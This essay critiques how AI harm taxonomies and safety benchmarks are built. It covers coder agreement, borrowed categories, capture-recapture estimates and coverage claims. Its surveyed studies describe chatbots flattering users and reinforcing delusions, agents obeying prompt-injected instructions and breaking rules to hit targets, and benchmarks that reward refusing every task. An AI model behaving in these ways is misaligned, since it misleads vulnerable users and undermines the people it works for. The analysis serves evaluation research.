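A narrow definition can make a category easier to apply, but high agreement between coders doesn't show that the category captures the whole harm. The code for isolation applies only when users say explicitly that they feel alone, misunderstood or cut off, and it excludes past loneliness. This probably helps explain the high kappa, but it also means the code misses people who have stopped seeing their friends and never mention it.

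Low agreement also makes it harder to know how common a harm is. The language model that coded the full chat logs found that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages. In the test, the model applied this code to 13 messages, and most of the human coders agreed on only 4. If the same proportion held throughout the logs, the true figure would be nearer 12%. Thirteen messages are too few for a firm correction, but the error probably isn't limited to this code. Of the 280 messages the test drew at random, ten for each of the 28 codes, the model found the relevant code in 49 and the human majority found it in 25.

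### Similar themes, different categories

Coders start with the same categories, but people who build taxonomies have to invent theirs, which gives them another way to disagree. In *The Place of Inter-Rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, Armstrong and colleagues (1997) asked six researchers to identify themes in one focus-group transcript. The researchers found similar themes but organized them differently.

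The coders agreed on the topics but not on where to draw the boundaries between them, and different data can't explain this because everyone read the same transcript. One transcript isn't enough to show how large the effect usually is. But when two AI harm taxonomies divide a topic differently, some of the difference may come simply from having different people do the work.

Research on sycophancy has a similar problem on a larger scale. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found several sets of subtypes that don't correspond neatly. One set includes changing an answer to suit the user, changing feedback to suit the user, and repeating the user's mistakes. Another includes emotional validation, indirectness, accepting the user's framing, and endorsing their moral position.

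Other researchers have divided sycophancy further. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) objects that earlier classifications overlook how chatbots align with users emotionally, and proposes three types of sycophancy with two dimensions that cut across them. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) uses psychometric methods to measure sycophancy as people perceive it, and divides it into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People tend to see excitement as a good thing, even though it is one facet of a supposed harm.

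Ye and colleagues tried to fit the literature into a single grid. Its columns separate sycophancy about what the user thinks from sycophancy about the user as a person, and its rows separate open behaviour from subtle behaviour. Each cell shows how many of the 70 papers cover it.

| | Factual claims | Opinions and values | Abilities and character | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
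| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

A chatbot that abandons a correct answer when the user objects belongs in the top left cell. One that softens its criticism of a user's work without praising it belongs in the implicit cell for abilities, which only one paper covers.

Two authors assigned the papers to cells independently, with 88.3% agreement. They don't report a kappa. If the percentage covers all eight cells for every paper, chance agreement would be about 64%, because most cells are empty for most papers. Kappa would then be about 0.67.

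The team then surveyed 106 experts in sycophancy and related fields. While 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, the experts disagreed about which behaviours count. They broadly accepted that favouring a user's opinions is sycophantic, whether the chatbot agrees openly or leaves out the other side. When the behaviour concerned the user as a person, they reliably recognised only explicit forms, such as flattery, and were divided over a gentle tone, softened feedback and avoiding criticism.

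These experts all work on sycophancy or something close to it, so even specialists disagree. This disagreement also affects the results of the chat-log study. Moore and colleagues count a chatbot's summaries of users' messages as sycophancy, and these appear in 36.3% of chatbot messages. A summary need not praise or agree with the user, so some of these experts would probably not count it.

Different definitions of sycophancy can reverse a model's ranking. The benchmark SycEval, which tests whether a model gives in when a user disputes a fact, ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic model tested. ELEPHANT, which measures validation and framing in personal advice, ranked Gemini the least sycophantic. The two results are compatible if a model can challenge users about their relationships and still give in on facts. But a buyer who saw only a "sycophancy" score would reach opposite conclusions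 about Gemini depending on the benchmark.

### Ethics papers and safety papers

A taxonomy builder's field may also influence the categories. Of the two large communities that research AI's dangers, AI ethics has mostly studied injustice and existing harms, while AI safety has mostly tried to anticipate risks from what AI systems can do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, built a separate taxonomy of risks for each community.

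The study drew on 3,555 papers, of which 1,775 were ethics papers from that field's two main conferences. Safety has no equivalent conference, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection, 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The detailed categories were refined over three rounds and grouped under broad headings adapted from earlier work.

| | AI ethics | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
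| Detailed categories | 60 | 56 |
| Broad categories | Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; information hazards; misinformation; malicious use; human-computer interaction; automation, access and environmental harms | Noise and outliers; domain-specific risks; lack of monitoring; lack of control enforcement; unsafe exploration; system misspecification; adversarial attacks; changing environments |
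| Most frequent detailed category | Bias in automated decisions (843 papers) | Suboptimal modelling choices (282 papers) |

Most of the ethics headings describe effects on people, while most of the safety headings describe faults in a system. For example, a model may make worse decisions because the world has changed since its training. The safety list has a heading for changing environments, and the ethics list has a category under discrimination for the resulting loss of fairness. Jacob Irwin's case would probably go in the safety list under "lack of control enforcement", which includes sycophancy. In the ethics list, it would go under human-computer interaction, which includes psychosis triggered by AI. Each of these two detailed categories has only five papers.

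The same two people built both the ethics list and the safety list by the same procedure, so the builders' own disciplines can't explain the contrast. The difference must come from the papers or from the earlier lists that supplied the broad headings, so it doesn't necessarily show that ethicists and safety researchers think differently. The earlier list used for ethics was by Weidinger and colleagues, whose work was also the starting point for the MIT AI Risk Repository's domains.

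The two fields also share more topics than their headings suggest. One author annotated the papers again with the two lists combined. Even among papers that barely engaged with the other field, 17% of the categories in ethics papers came from the safety list, and 28% of those in safety papers came from the ethics list. Shared topics included unexplained decisions, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance.

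These percentages come from the author's own reading of titles and abstracts, with at most three categories assigned to each paper. The author randomised the order of the papers and categories to reduce bias, but nobody else annotated the papers independently. Other studies have found only moderate agreement between coders, so a second coder might have produced different percentages.

The authors did check a different part of the work, in which a language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. Agreement between the model and the authors was initially a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the authors read the model's reasons and changed their own answers where those reasons convinced them, so the first pair of figures is a better measure of independent agreement. By the final scores, 95.4%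 of papers hardly engage with the other field.

AI ethics and AI safety both attract people from several disciplines, in different proportions, so neither is really a discipline itself. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave open how much this mix shapes the problems each field studies and its standards of evidence.

Some lists state more clearly where their categories come from. HARM66+ derives its harms from ethical theories. Rowe and colleagues describe IBM's AI Risk Atlas as taking an engineering perspective. It divides its risks into training, inference (when the model is in use), output and non-technical risks. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on medical records without permission, and the chatbot later reveals one of them. An engineer would want to separate the training failure from the output failure because they need different fixes. An ethicist could reasonably treat both as violations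 of the patient's privacy.

### Separating discipline, method and data

Such differences are hard to attribute to discipline because discipline usually varies along with method and data. Clinicians coded the report forms by rating a fixed set of variables. Technology researchers built the Reddit taxonomy by having a language model group half a million posts. If one list has more symptoms and the other more software faults, the reason could be the people, the procedure or the material.

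Each existing study holds some factors constant. Armstrong and colleagues had different analysts work from the same data. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh kept the builders and the method the same but changed the literature. In a study of AI agents at work, La Malfa and colleagues had the same workers sort the same scenarios under three finished taxonomies, but those taxonomies differed in almost everything else.

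A crossed design would vary all three factors in every combination. Here is a small version:

1. Choose two disciplines (say psychiatry and computer science), two kinds of data (chat logs and written reports) and two methods (bottom-up, and top-down from a fixed starting list). This gives eight combinations.
2. Recruit two independent teams for each combination, 16 in all, and give every team the same purpose, such as deciding what to test before a chatbot's release.
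3. Have each team write a codebook without seeing the others' work.
4. Have new coders, who built none of the taxonomies, apply every codebook to one shared set of cases. At least two coders should use each codebook.
5. Calculate the adjusted Rand index for every pair of codebooks.

Each combination needs a second team because otherwise a difference between the psychiatrists and the computer scientists could just be the kind of difference that Armstrong and colleagues found between individuals. With 16 teams, 8 pairs share all three factors, 16 pairs differ only in discipline, 16 only in data and 16 only in method.

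Suppose the average scores came out like this (the numbers are invented):

| What differs | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| Only the coder, with the same codebook | 0.70 |
| Only the team | 0.55 |
| Team and discipline | 0.50 |
| Team and method | 0.45 |
| Team and data | 0.30 |

Suppose that, with the same taxonomy, using a different team lowered agreement by 0.15, a different discipline lowered it by another 0.05, and different data lowered it by another 0.25. Agreement would be well below 1 before anyone changed the taxonomy, and we could say that the data mattered much more than the discipline. If changing the discipline caused a much larger drop, we might instead conclude that clinicians and engineers see different harms in the same conversation.

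The shared cases would need to contain all the information required to apply any of the codebooks. If they were only chat logs, a category for job loss would stay mostly empty, and the codebooks based on reports would be at a disadvantage. Ideally, each case would include the full log, the user's account and an account from someone close to them. The Human Line Project's anonymised logs and reports can't be matched to each other, so researchers would have to ask people for both.

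Coders would also need an option for cases that fit no category, and a rule for choosing one main category when several apply. Otherwise the Rand index could reflect how coders handled these cases more than where the boundaries between categories fall.

Keeping the teams independent would be harder. The organisers could ban them from consulting existing taxonomies, but many specialists have already read the best-known ones, and a language model used for coding was probably trained on them.

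## Borrowing between taxonomies and what overlap can prove

Most people who build AI harm taxonomies have read other people's, so agreement between their lists is weaker evidence that a harm is real. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a careful team lists 80% of the harms that occur and 20% of the supposed harms that don't. A harm's appearance on that list then multiplies the odds that it is real by 4 (0.8 / 0.2). If a second team works independently and lists it too, the odds are multiplied by 4 again, for a total factor of 16. If the second team copied the first, the factor stays at 4. If the second team copies half of the first list unchecked and judges the rest for itself, the factor is about 6.

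### Who borrowed from whom

Several teams state openly what they took from earlier work.

| Later taxonomy | What it took | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository domains | Six areas from Weidinger and colleagues (2022) | A seventh domain and several subdomains |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Ten categories from CSET | Three categories |
| Li, Bickersteth and colleagues | Nine categories from Abercrombie and colleagues, two from Weidinger and colleagues (2023), one from Lee and colleagues | One harm |

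The MIT domains and the taxonomy by Li and colleagues both have top-level categories for misinformation and for toxicity. Both taxonomies drew these categories from papers by Weidinger's group, so the overlap doesn't show that a list based on literature and a list based on incidents agree independently.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether a team borrowed a category. Li and colleagues created one called "Privacy & Security", which is also the name of a domain in the MIT repository. They filled it with privacy risks that Lee and colleagues had drawn from 321 reported incidents. They also cite the MIT repository, so the name may have come from there, but it could be a coincidence because privacy and security are an obvious pair.

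Borrowing also inflates counts of how many documents mention a harm. In Slattery and colleagues' collection, 12 documents mention AI systems that work worse for some groups than for others. Three of the 12 are papers by Weidinger's group, from 2021, 2022 and 2023. A fourth is by Li and colleagues, who used the 2023 paper. Counting those four as one source leaves at most nine independent sources.

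Influence can even go both ways. Li and colleagues used an early version of MIT's causal scheme to think of ways generative AI might fail. The MIT team later added the resulting paper to its collection.

Teams share cases as well as categories. CSET developed its harm framework while annotating the AI Incident Database, so we would expect its categories to fit when MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* applies ten of them to the same database. Abercrombie and colleagues worked from the AIAAIC Repository, which was also one of the two sources for Li and colleagues' 499 incidents.

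Li and colleagues found only one harm in those 499 incidents that they had not already found in earlier work. The other 40 came from the literature, some with heavy changes. Earlier authors may have already identified nearly every harm, but two coders working from a long list can also fit almost any case into it, which is also the weakness of best-fit synthesis. The incidents are independent evidence that most of the 40 inherited harms occur. They are much weaker evidence that the harms are divided in the right places, because the coders had the divisions before they read the incidents.

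Li and colleagues also write that there is "some consensus" on the broad domains of AI risk. They cite only one work for their list of those domains, the taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues, which supplied nine of Li and colleagues' 12 categories. Treating both papers as evidence of a consensus would therefore count much of the same evidence twice.

This problem will probably get worse, because Slattery and colleagues recommend that new frameworks consider including more of the risks in their MIT repository. That is good advice for anyone who wants a complete list, but a new framework that follows it will match the repository partly because its builders consulted the repository.

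### How independent is the Reddit taxonomy?

Rowe and colleagues make the strongest claim of independence. They had a language model sort Reddit posts about AI harm, and they write that they built their taxonomy "without seeding or anchoring on existing AI harm taxonomies". This seems true of the step that produced the categories, since the model received a list of concepts from the posts and no earlier taxonomy. But earlier work could still have influenced the taxonomy in other ways.

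One is the codebook used for the summaries from which the model extracted its concepts. The codebook drew partly on the categories of the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor. Its influence was probably small, because none of its six headings is a list of harms. The heading most likely to have influenced the taxonomy is the one for the type of data involved. Its options include personally identifiable information and synthetic data, and the finished taxonomy has subcategories for leaks of personally identifiable information and for abuse of synthetic media. Reddit users complain about both, but they may not have divided their complaints into those categories.

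The language model is a bigger concern because Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was almost certainly trained on a great deal of writing about AI harm, quite possibly including the MIT repository and the papers by Weidinger's group. That would explain why its definitions include technical causes that the people posting could not have known. The model also did every step, from filtering the posts to assigning the final labels, so a pattern it learned from the literature could have affected the result at several steps.

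The 90 Reddit forums the team used to develop its filter included r/AIsafety, r/AIethics and r/AIDangers, where users are likely to know the experts' arguments. A post there about AI taking over is therefore not independent of the expert literature, even if no researcher or model changed its wording.

But there is good evidence that the model didn't just repeat the literature. It left out environmental harm and the concentration of power, which the literature covers, and included grief over a discontinued AI companion, which has no direct equivalent in the expert taxonomies that Rowe and colleagues reviewed. The posts therefore clearly influenced which topics made the list. The literature is more likely to have influenced how the model named and divided them.

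This makes the agreement on topics between the Reddit and MIT lists more convincing than any similarity in their category boundaries. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how human researchers would have divided the same posts.

### How to test for a hidden common source

Rowe and colleagues suggest comparing taxonomies that different models, prompts and settings produce from the same data. Running the same model again would reveal little, because they had set it to give the same answer each time. A fuller test could go like this:

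1. Ask the same model for a two-level taxonomy of AI harms without showing it any posts. This gives a baseline of what it would write from memory.
2. Rewrite the summaries without the codebook, extract new concepts and build the taxonomy again.
3. Give the original concepts to models from other companies.
4. Print a random sample of perhaps 300 concepts on cards, and ask people who have never seen an AI harm taxonomy to sort them into groups. Librarians might be a good choice, since they are used to classifying things.
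5. Have the models sort the same 300 concepts, and have trained coders sort them into the MIT subdomains. Then calculate the adjusted Rand index for each pair of groupings.

The baseline is the cheapest part and might be the most informative. If a category appears in the version from memory, its presence in the Reddit taxonomy adds little evidence. If it appears only when the model has seen the posts, the posts probably put it there. Grief over a lost companion might well pass this test, and hallucination surely wouldn't. (Hallucination would still be a real harm, of course. We would just need other evidence for it, such as the number of posts.)

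Agreement between models would be hard to interpret, because companies train their models on much of the same text. If Gemini and its competitors produced similar groups, the cause could be the posts or the shared training text. Comparing the models' groups with the human sorters' groups helps to separate these explanations. If the models' groups closely matched one another and the MIT subdomains, but the librarians' groups matched neither, that would suggest the models had learned the experts' boundaries. If the librarians' groups also came close to the MIT subdomains, shared training text would be a much less likely explanation for the boundaries.

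Another option is a model trained only on text from before 2021, which would include few of the documents in the MIT collection. The model would be much weaker than current ones and would have no information about ChatGPT, but it might still be able to sort short phrases into groups.

Finding suitable human sorters would be harder than paying for the models, because anyone who follows the news has some idea of what experts worry about.

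### Estimating the harms that nobody listed

Independence matters even more if we want to use overlap to estimate how many harms are missing from every list. Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture for a similar problem. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and see how many have marks. If two-thirds of the second batch are marked, the first catch probably contained about two-thirds of all the fish.

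With taxonomies, the first list plays the part of the first catch. If list A has $n_A$ harms, list B has $n_B$, and they share $m$, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A \times n_B}{m}$$

Suppose list A has 20 harms, list B has 15, and 10 are on both. Two-thirds of B's harms are also on A, so A probably has about two-thirds of all harms, which makes the total 30 (20 × 15 / 10). Together the lists contain 25 different harms (20 + 15 − 10), so an estimated five harms are on neither list.

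Borrowing increases the overlap between the lists, which makes them look more complete. The table shows how different kinds of borrowing affect the same example.

| How list B was made | B's length | Shared with A | Estimated total | On either list | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 15 | 10 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Four of B's own harms replaced with four from A | 15 | 14 | 21.4 | 21 | 0.4 |
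| Four harms from A added to B | 19 | 14 | 27.1 | 25 | 2.1 |
| All of A's other harms added to B | 25 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

In the second row, almost nothing seems to be missing, although the two teams found fewer harms between them than in the first row. In the last row, the estimate of missing harms is zero however many are actually missing, because B contains everything on A. The overlap then equals the length of A, and the formula always gives the length of B as the total. The MIT domains grew from the Weidinger list and roughly fit this case, so comparing the two can't show what both have missed.

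With three or more lists, statisticians can estimate whether particular pairs overlap more than independent lists would and correct for it, but they can't detect a source that influenced every list in the same way. If all the teams had read the same famous paper, or used language models that had read it, the lists could look independent and complete but have the same gaps.

### Why harms are harder to count than fish

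Even without borrowing, capture-recapture needs conditions that harm taxonomies rarely meet. It assumes that harms are as distinct and countable as fish, but where one harm ends and the next begins is partly a choice. Rowe and colleagues point out that they have four subcategories for privacy where MIT has a single broad one. Suppose list B divided one of its 10 shared harms into four in the same way, and only one of the four counted as a match. B would then have 18 harms. The estimated total would rise from 30 to 36, and the estimated number missing from both lists would rise from five to eight, even though nobody had found a new harm.

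The Reddit and MIT lists show how much the estimated total can vary with real data. Of the 47 Reddit subcategories, 40 have some counterpart in the MIT list, which would imply about 28 harms in total, counted in MIT's broad subdomains. The Reddit taxonomy covers 21 of the 24 MIT subdomains at least partly, which would imply about 54 harms, counted in Reddit's narrower subcategories. If only the 13 full matches count, the total is about 87. We shouldn't use any of these totals as an estimate of how many AI harms exist.

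The method also assumes that a category covers the same harms on both lists. If one team uses "dependence" for people who can't stop talking to a chatbot and another uses it for businesses that can't operate without one, matching the names counts an overlap that doesn't exist. The false overlap makes the lists look more complete, as borrowing does.

Another assumption is that every harm is equally visible. Suppose there are really 40 harms, of which 15 are conspicuous (such as deepfake fraud) and 25 are obscure (such as a slow loss of skill). Two independent teams each find 80% of the conspicuous harms and 20% of the obscure ones, so each lists 17. On average, they share 10.6 harms, nearly all of them conspicuous. The formula gives a total of about 27, which suggests that about four harms are missing from both lists, when about 17 are. The estimate is too low because both teams, though working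 independently, were more likely to find the conspicuous harms.

Visibility can also make the formula overestimate the number of undiscovered harms. If one source mainly covers what happens inside conversations and another mainly covers what happens afterwards, few harms will appear in both, and the estimate will be very high.

The set of harms also needs to stay the same, but it changes over time. For example, nobody could have grieved for GPT-4o in 2022 because it didn't exist yet. If a 2026 list contains a harm that a 2022 list lacks, the earlier team may not have missed anything.

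Capture-recapture is better suited to counting incidents than kinds of harm, because researchers can match a particular arrest or crash across two databases as a single event. But incident databases often rely on the same news stories, so they would probably overlap more than independent databases would, and the estimate of unrecorded incidents would be too low.

### Five reporting systems in one hospital

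Hospitals have recorded harm in several ways for much longer than AI companies have, and researchers have compared these methods directly. In *Integrating Incident Data from Five Reporting Systems to Assess Patient Safety*, Levtzion-Korach, Frankel, Alcalai and colleagues (2010) sorted reports from five systems in a single hospital into the same 23 categories. They found little overlap between the systems, and differences between hospitals or taxonomies can't explain that result.

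| System | What stood out |
|---|---|
| Adverse event reports | Identification problems, especially mislabelled specimens |
| Patient complaints | Communication problems |
| Malpractice claims | Clinical judgement (the largest category), communication problems |
| Executive walk rounds, in which managers visit wards | Equipment and supplies |

The fifth system was risk management. Doctors made 50% of its reports but only 2.5% of the adverse event reports, most of which came from nurses. It isn't surprising that staff who do different jobs report different problems.

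Communication problems were common in both patient complaints and malpractice claims. Poor communication may be one of the hospital's biggest problems, or the two systems may agree largely because both rely mainly on reports from patients. Patients can easily tell when nobody has explained something to them, but they are unlikely to spot a mislabelled specimen. An AI developer would face the same difficulty if frustration ranked first in both a user survey and a user forum.

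Timing may explain some of the differences. The malpractice claims dated from 1996 to 2006, while the other data covered 22 months, according to a summary of the study by CRICO (2010), the insurer whose database supplied the claims. The hospital, Brigham and Women's in Boston, could have fixed some of the older problems before staff reported the newer ones.

The hospital study also shows why low overlap is a poor guide to how much is missing. Its abstract says only that there was "little overlap", so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose two of the systems each reported problems in 10 of the 23 categories and had two categories in common. Capture-recapture would estimate a total of 50 categories, more than twice as many as the researchers used. But the overlap would be low because each system was good at detecting different things, not because there were dozens of undiscovered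 categories.

Levtzion-Korach and colleagues recommend that hospitals use many kinds of reporting and combine the results. Shojania reaches the same conclusion in a commentary summarized in *The elephant of patient safety* on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site. Shojania reviewed 18 sources of safety data and found that each could be useful for particular types of harm, but none should be used alone.

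AI harm data should overlap even less than the hospital's data did. The five systems covered the same hospital and used one set of categories. Reddit posts, news reports and donated chats come from different people using different products, and each team sorts them in its own way. We would therefore expect low overlap between AI taxonomies even if every harm on every list were real.

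## What coverage claims in safety evaluations measure

A coverage claim is a statement that an evaluation tests all, or a given share, of the relevant harms. The share is the number of categories with a test divided by the number of categories in some taxonomy. Nobody has a complete list of AI harms, and capture-recapture can't reliably estimate how many are missing, so whoever makes the claim has to choose which taxonomy to use.

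### One test set, three percentages

Suppose a team has written a set of test prompts for a chatbot. The team compares the prompts with an expert taxonomy that has 10 broad categories and 40 subcategories, and then with 12 categories that other researchers drew from user reports. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Denominator | Categories with a test | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 broad expert categories | 9 | 90% |
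| 40 expert subcategories | 18 | 45% |
| 12 categories from user reports | 5 | 42% |

All three percentages are correct and describe the same prompts. The first is twice the second because a broad category counts as covered once any of its subcategories has a test. With ten broad categories of four subcategories each, a team could cover 90% of the broad categories with tests in as few as 9 of the 40 subcategories (22.5%) or as many as 36 (90%).

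The last two percentages are close, but the categories left untested may be entirely different. The untested expert subcategories might include weapons and election interference, while the untested user categories might include excessive refusals and grief for a discontinued companion. Adding prompts about weapons would raise the 45% without changing the 42%.

The team could also raise its coverage from 9 out of 10 to 9 out of 9 without writing any prompts, by declaring the one untested broad category out of scope. That may be reasonable (a chatbot that can't make images doesn't need a test for fake photos), but readers can't judge the exclusion unless they know about it.

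These fractions also give every category equal weight. If each user report had one label and the seven untested categories accounted for 80% of the reports, the tests would cover 42% of the categories but at most 20% of the reports.

### Where benchmark builders get their lists

AILuminate, a widely used industry benchmark, tests chatbots for 12 hazards: violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, specialized advice and sexual content. A working group at the nonprofit MLCommons chose the hazards by consensus. According to *AILuminate* (2025), anyone could join the group, but most members were researchers and engineers.

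The group drew up its first list over 10 weeks, discussing it at weekly meetings. According to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), members refined the definitions by writing and reviewing test prompts, and compared their categories with those of 17 other taxonomies. This method is practical for building a benchmark, but it favours hazards that fit into a prompt.

The benchmark sends one prompt and scores one reply. MLCommons excludes hazards that need a longer context or repeated interaction, and gives bias as an example. Jacob Irwin's case would have no obvious place on the hazard list, because ChatGPT's messages affirmed a theory about physics and none needed to mention a crime or self-harm.

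What a benchmark covers depends as much on how it defines each category as on which categories it lists. Under "specialized advice", a reply about medicine or law is acceptable if it includes a disclaimer, so a wrong dose with a warning to consult a doctor would seem to pass. The grades are mostly relative to a reference system. "Good" means a system gave 0.5 to 1.5 times as many unacceptable replies as the reference. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models scored "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use, and that every model tested did worse on prompts designed to get around its safeguards.

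A longer list has the same problem. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that existing benchmarks repeat some categories and miss others, so they built their own taxonomy with 20 main areas and 94 finer dimensions. They divided six of the areas into exactly five dimensions each, probably because they wanted a neat design. The benchmark covers all 94 dimensions, as expected when the same team wrote the list and the tests.

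*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 81% test only for known risks defined in advance. Their measured coverage therefore doesn't fall when they miss a harm that nobody has identified.

### A question in every category

In test design, content validity is how well a set of tasks covers its subject. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can produce the same score every time and still cover its subject badly.

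Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, measured how well common benchmarks cover the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. They used a list of 13 capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and 9 propensities, meaning tendencies such as discriminatory bias. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the capabilities and propensities each question tests.

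The result depends on how many questions a category needs before it counts.

| Minimum number of questions | Categories covered, out of 22 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 77% |
| 100 | 12 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 27% |

Five categories had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion between AI systems, and coordination failures between them. Autonomy had five questions, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had 17, so both count as covered in the first row.

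A category may contain thousands of questions and still not test what its name suggests. The category for handling several kinds of media had 9,502 questions, but most only described something visual in words, such as a geometry diagram. The label "tendency to hallucinate" applied to more than 100,000 questions, mainly because any wrong answer to a factual question counted as a hallucination. Only 738 of them came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to draw out false statements. Many of the 813 questions on misalignment with human values came from philosophy exams, which test whether a model knows what philosophers such as Kant thought, not whether it behaves well.

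Prandi and colleagues then grouped the categories under the Code's four systemic risks. Harmful manipulation appeared to have 88.2% coverage, while loss of control had 0.4%. The manipulation figure is high because the team counted hallucination and bias under manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the collection, tested whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. Some questions had several labels, so the 88.2% may count them more than once.

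The gaps are real for these six benchmarks, but they don't show what developers leave untested. The team's survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic also used SecureBio, a biosecurity test that the team didn't include. The zeros are also hard to check. Gemini's classifications agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions (kappa 0.75 for capabilities), but a sample that size would probably contain none of the 17 weapons questions, so the average agreement reveals little about how well Gemini identifies rare categories.

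Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) built on this work in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. They chose 19 benchmarks, used the MIT AI Risk Repository to link each one to harms, and linked those harms to the same four systemic risks. Their public dashboard grades AI companies on all four. Coverage of the four risks is now 100%, though they warn that particular harms may be weakly represented or absent.

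The dashboard also shows how much a score can change while coverage stays the same. The team reworded each test item in several ways and placed it in a longer simulated task. The 18 models scored 14 to 37 points lower when each item counted only at its worst score than when its scores were averaged. Some of this drop is expected, because the lowest of several varying scores is always below their average. A human checker also judged that 17% of the sampled rewrites no longer tested the original harm. But averaging still hides a weakness in models that refuse a dangerous request in one wording and answer it in another.

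### Do models rank the same on different benchmarks?

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorts 40 benchmarks by 10 risks. These benchmarks test agents, which can act through tools such as email or a file system. Nine of the risks are the main focus of at least one benchmark, so coverage is 90%. The tenth, robustness, is a side topic in seven benchmarks, so coverage rises to 100% if side topics count.

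Some of the nine have large gaps. Seven benchmarks focus on an agent's memory, and the six devoted to it all test attacks, such as planting false information. None tests whether an agent loses an instruction like "confirm before acting" when it summarises a long history to save space. This can happen without an attacker, and already has in real use. Also, 24 of the 40 benchmarks measure only unsafe behaviour, so an agent that refused every task could get a perfect score.

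The team also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests, and ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules to meet a target. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Higher scores indicate less safe behavior.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
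|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No result | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Li, Fung and colleagues measured agreement among the four rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical, and got 0.10 (p = 0.94). Four random rankings would average about 0.25, so there is no sign of agreement.

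Different rankings are no surprise when benchmarks test different risks. The two prompt injection benchmarks are more troubling, because they belong to the same category. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 got the worst possible score on one and the best possible score on the other. A developer could truthfully claim to have tested for prompt injection and report either result. (Even the perfect score is less reassuring than it looks. It comes from 50 attacks, and the 95% confidence interval allows a true failure rate of up to 7%.)

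The AgentDojo scores need checking because they show some of the strongest models obeying every hidden instruction, while the same models obeyed none on InjecAgent. The team argues that the scores are genuine because models rank similarly across AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, but the rankings would be just as similar if the scale had been accidentally reversed. With the scale reversed, Grok 4.20 would come last on all four benchmarks among the 11 models with complete results. Recalculating W from the rounded scores gives about 0.19 as published and 0.56 with AgentDojo reversed. The paper contains no direct evidence of such a mistake, but its main finding depends heavily on this one benchmark.

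### How evaluations inherit a method's view

An evaluation also has the strengths and gaps of the method used to create its categories. *DelusionEval* takes its 16 chatbot behaviours from Moore and colleagues' chat-log codes. Researchers picked 589 excerpts from real conversations, usually about 20 messages long, in which the original chatbot showed at least one of these behaviours. For each user message, the model under test receives the conversation up to that point and writes the next reply, which GPT-5.1 scores.

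Adding earlier messages to a test can reveal problems that a single prompt can't. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Other teams can't repeat that part with the same data, because the researchers couldn't reliably remove personal details from the long histories and released only the shorter ones.

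Chatbots showed delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a false belief, in 86.2% of the original replies. GPT-4o had written most of these, but its rate was only 50.3% when it was rerun on the same conversations. The researchers had chosen stretches in which the chatbot behaved badly, so almost any new set of replies would look better. GPT-5.4's rate of 15.6% is therefore more fairly compared with the 50.3%, and it is still much lower.

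*DelusionEval* also can't show how a conversation would have gone with the model being tested. The user's next message is always a response to the old chatbot, so even if the model's reply would have talked the user out of a delusion, the user still holds it in the next message.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, starts from clinical problems instead of logs. Its 30 scenarios each pair one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, obsessive-compulsive disorder, mania and insecure attachment) with one of six things a user might want, such as approval for a risky plan or agreement that nothing is wrong. In each scenario, a language model plays the user, and a judge rates the chatbot on 13 aspects of mental health safety, including belief reinforcement and stigma.

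The clinical approach adds a harm that users would be unlikely to report. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder may repeatedly ask whether they are safe, and a chatbot that keeps saying yes can strengthen the compulsion. The user may well be grateful for each answer, and a coder without clinical training might read the chat log as kind and miss the harm.

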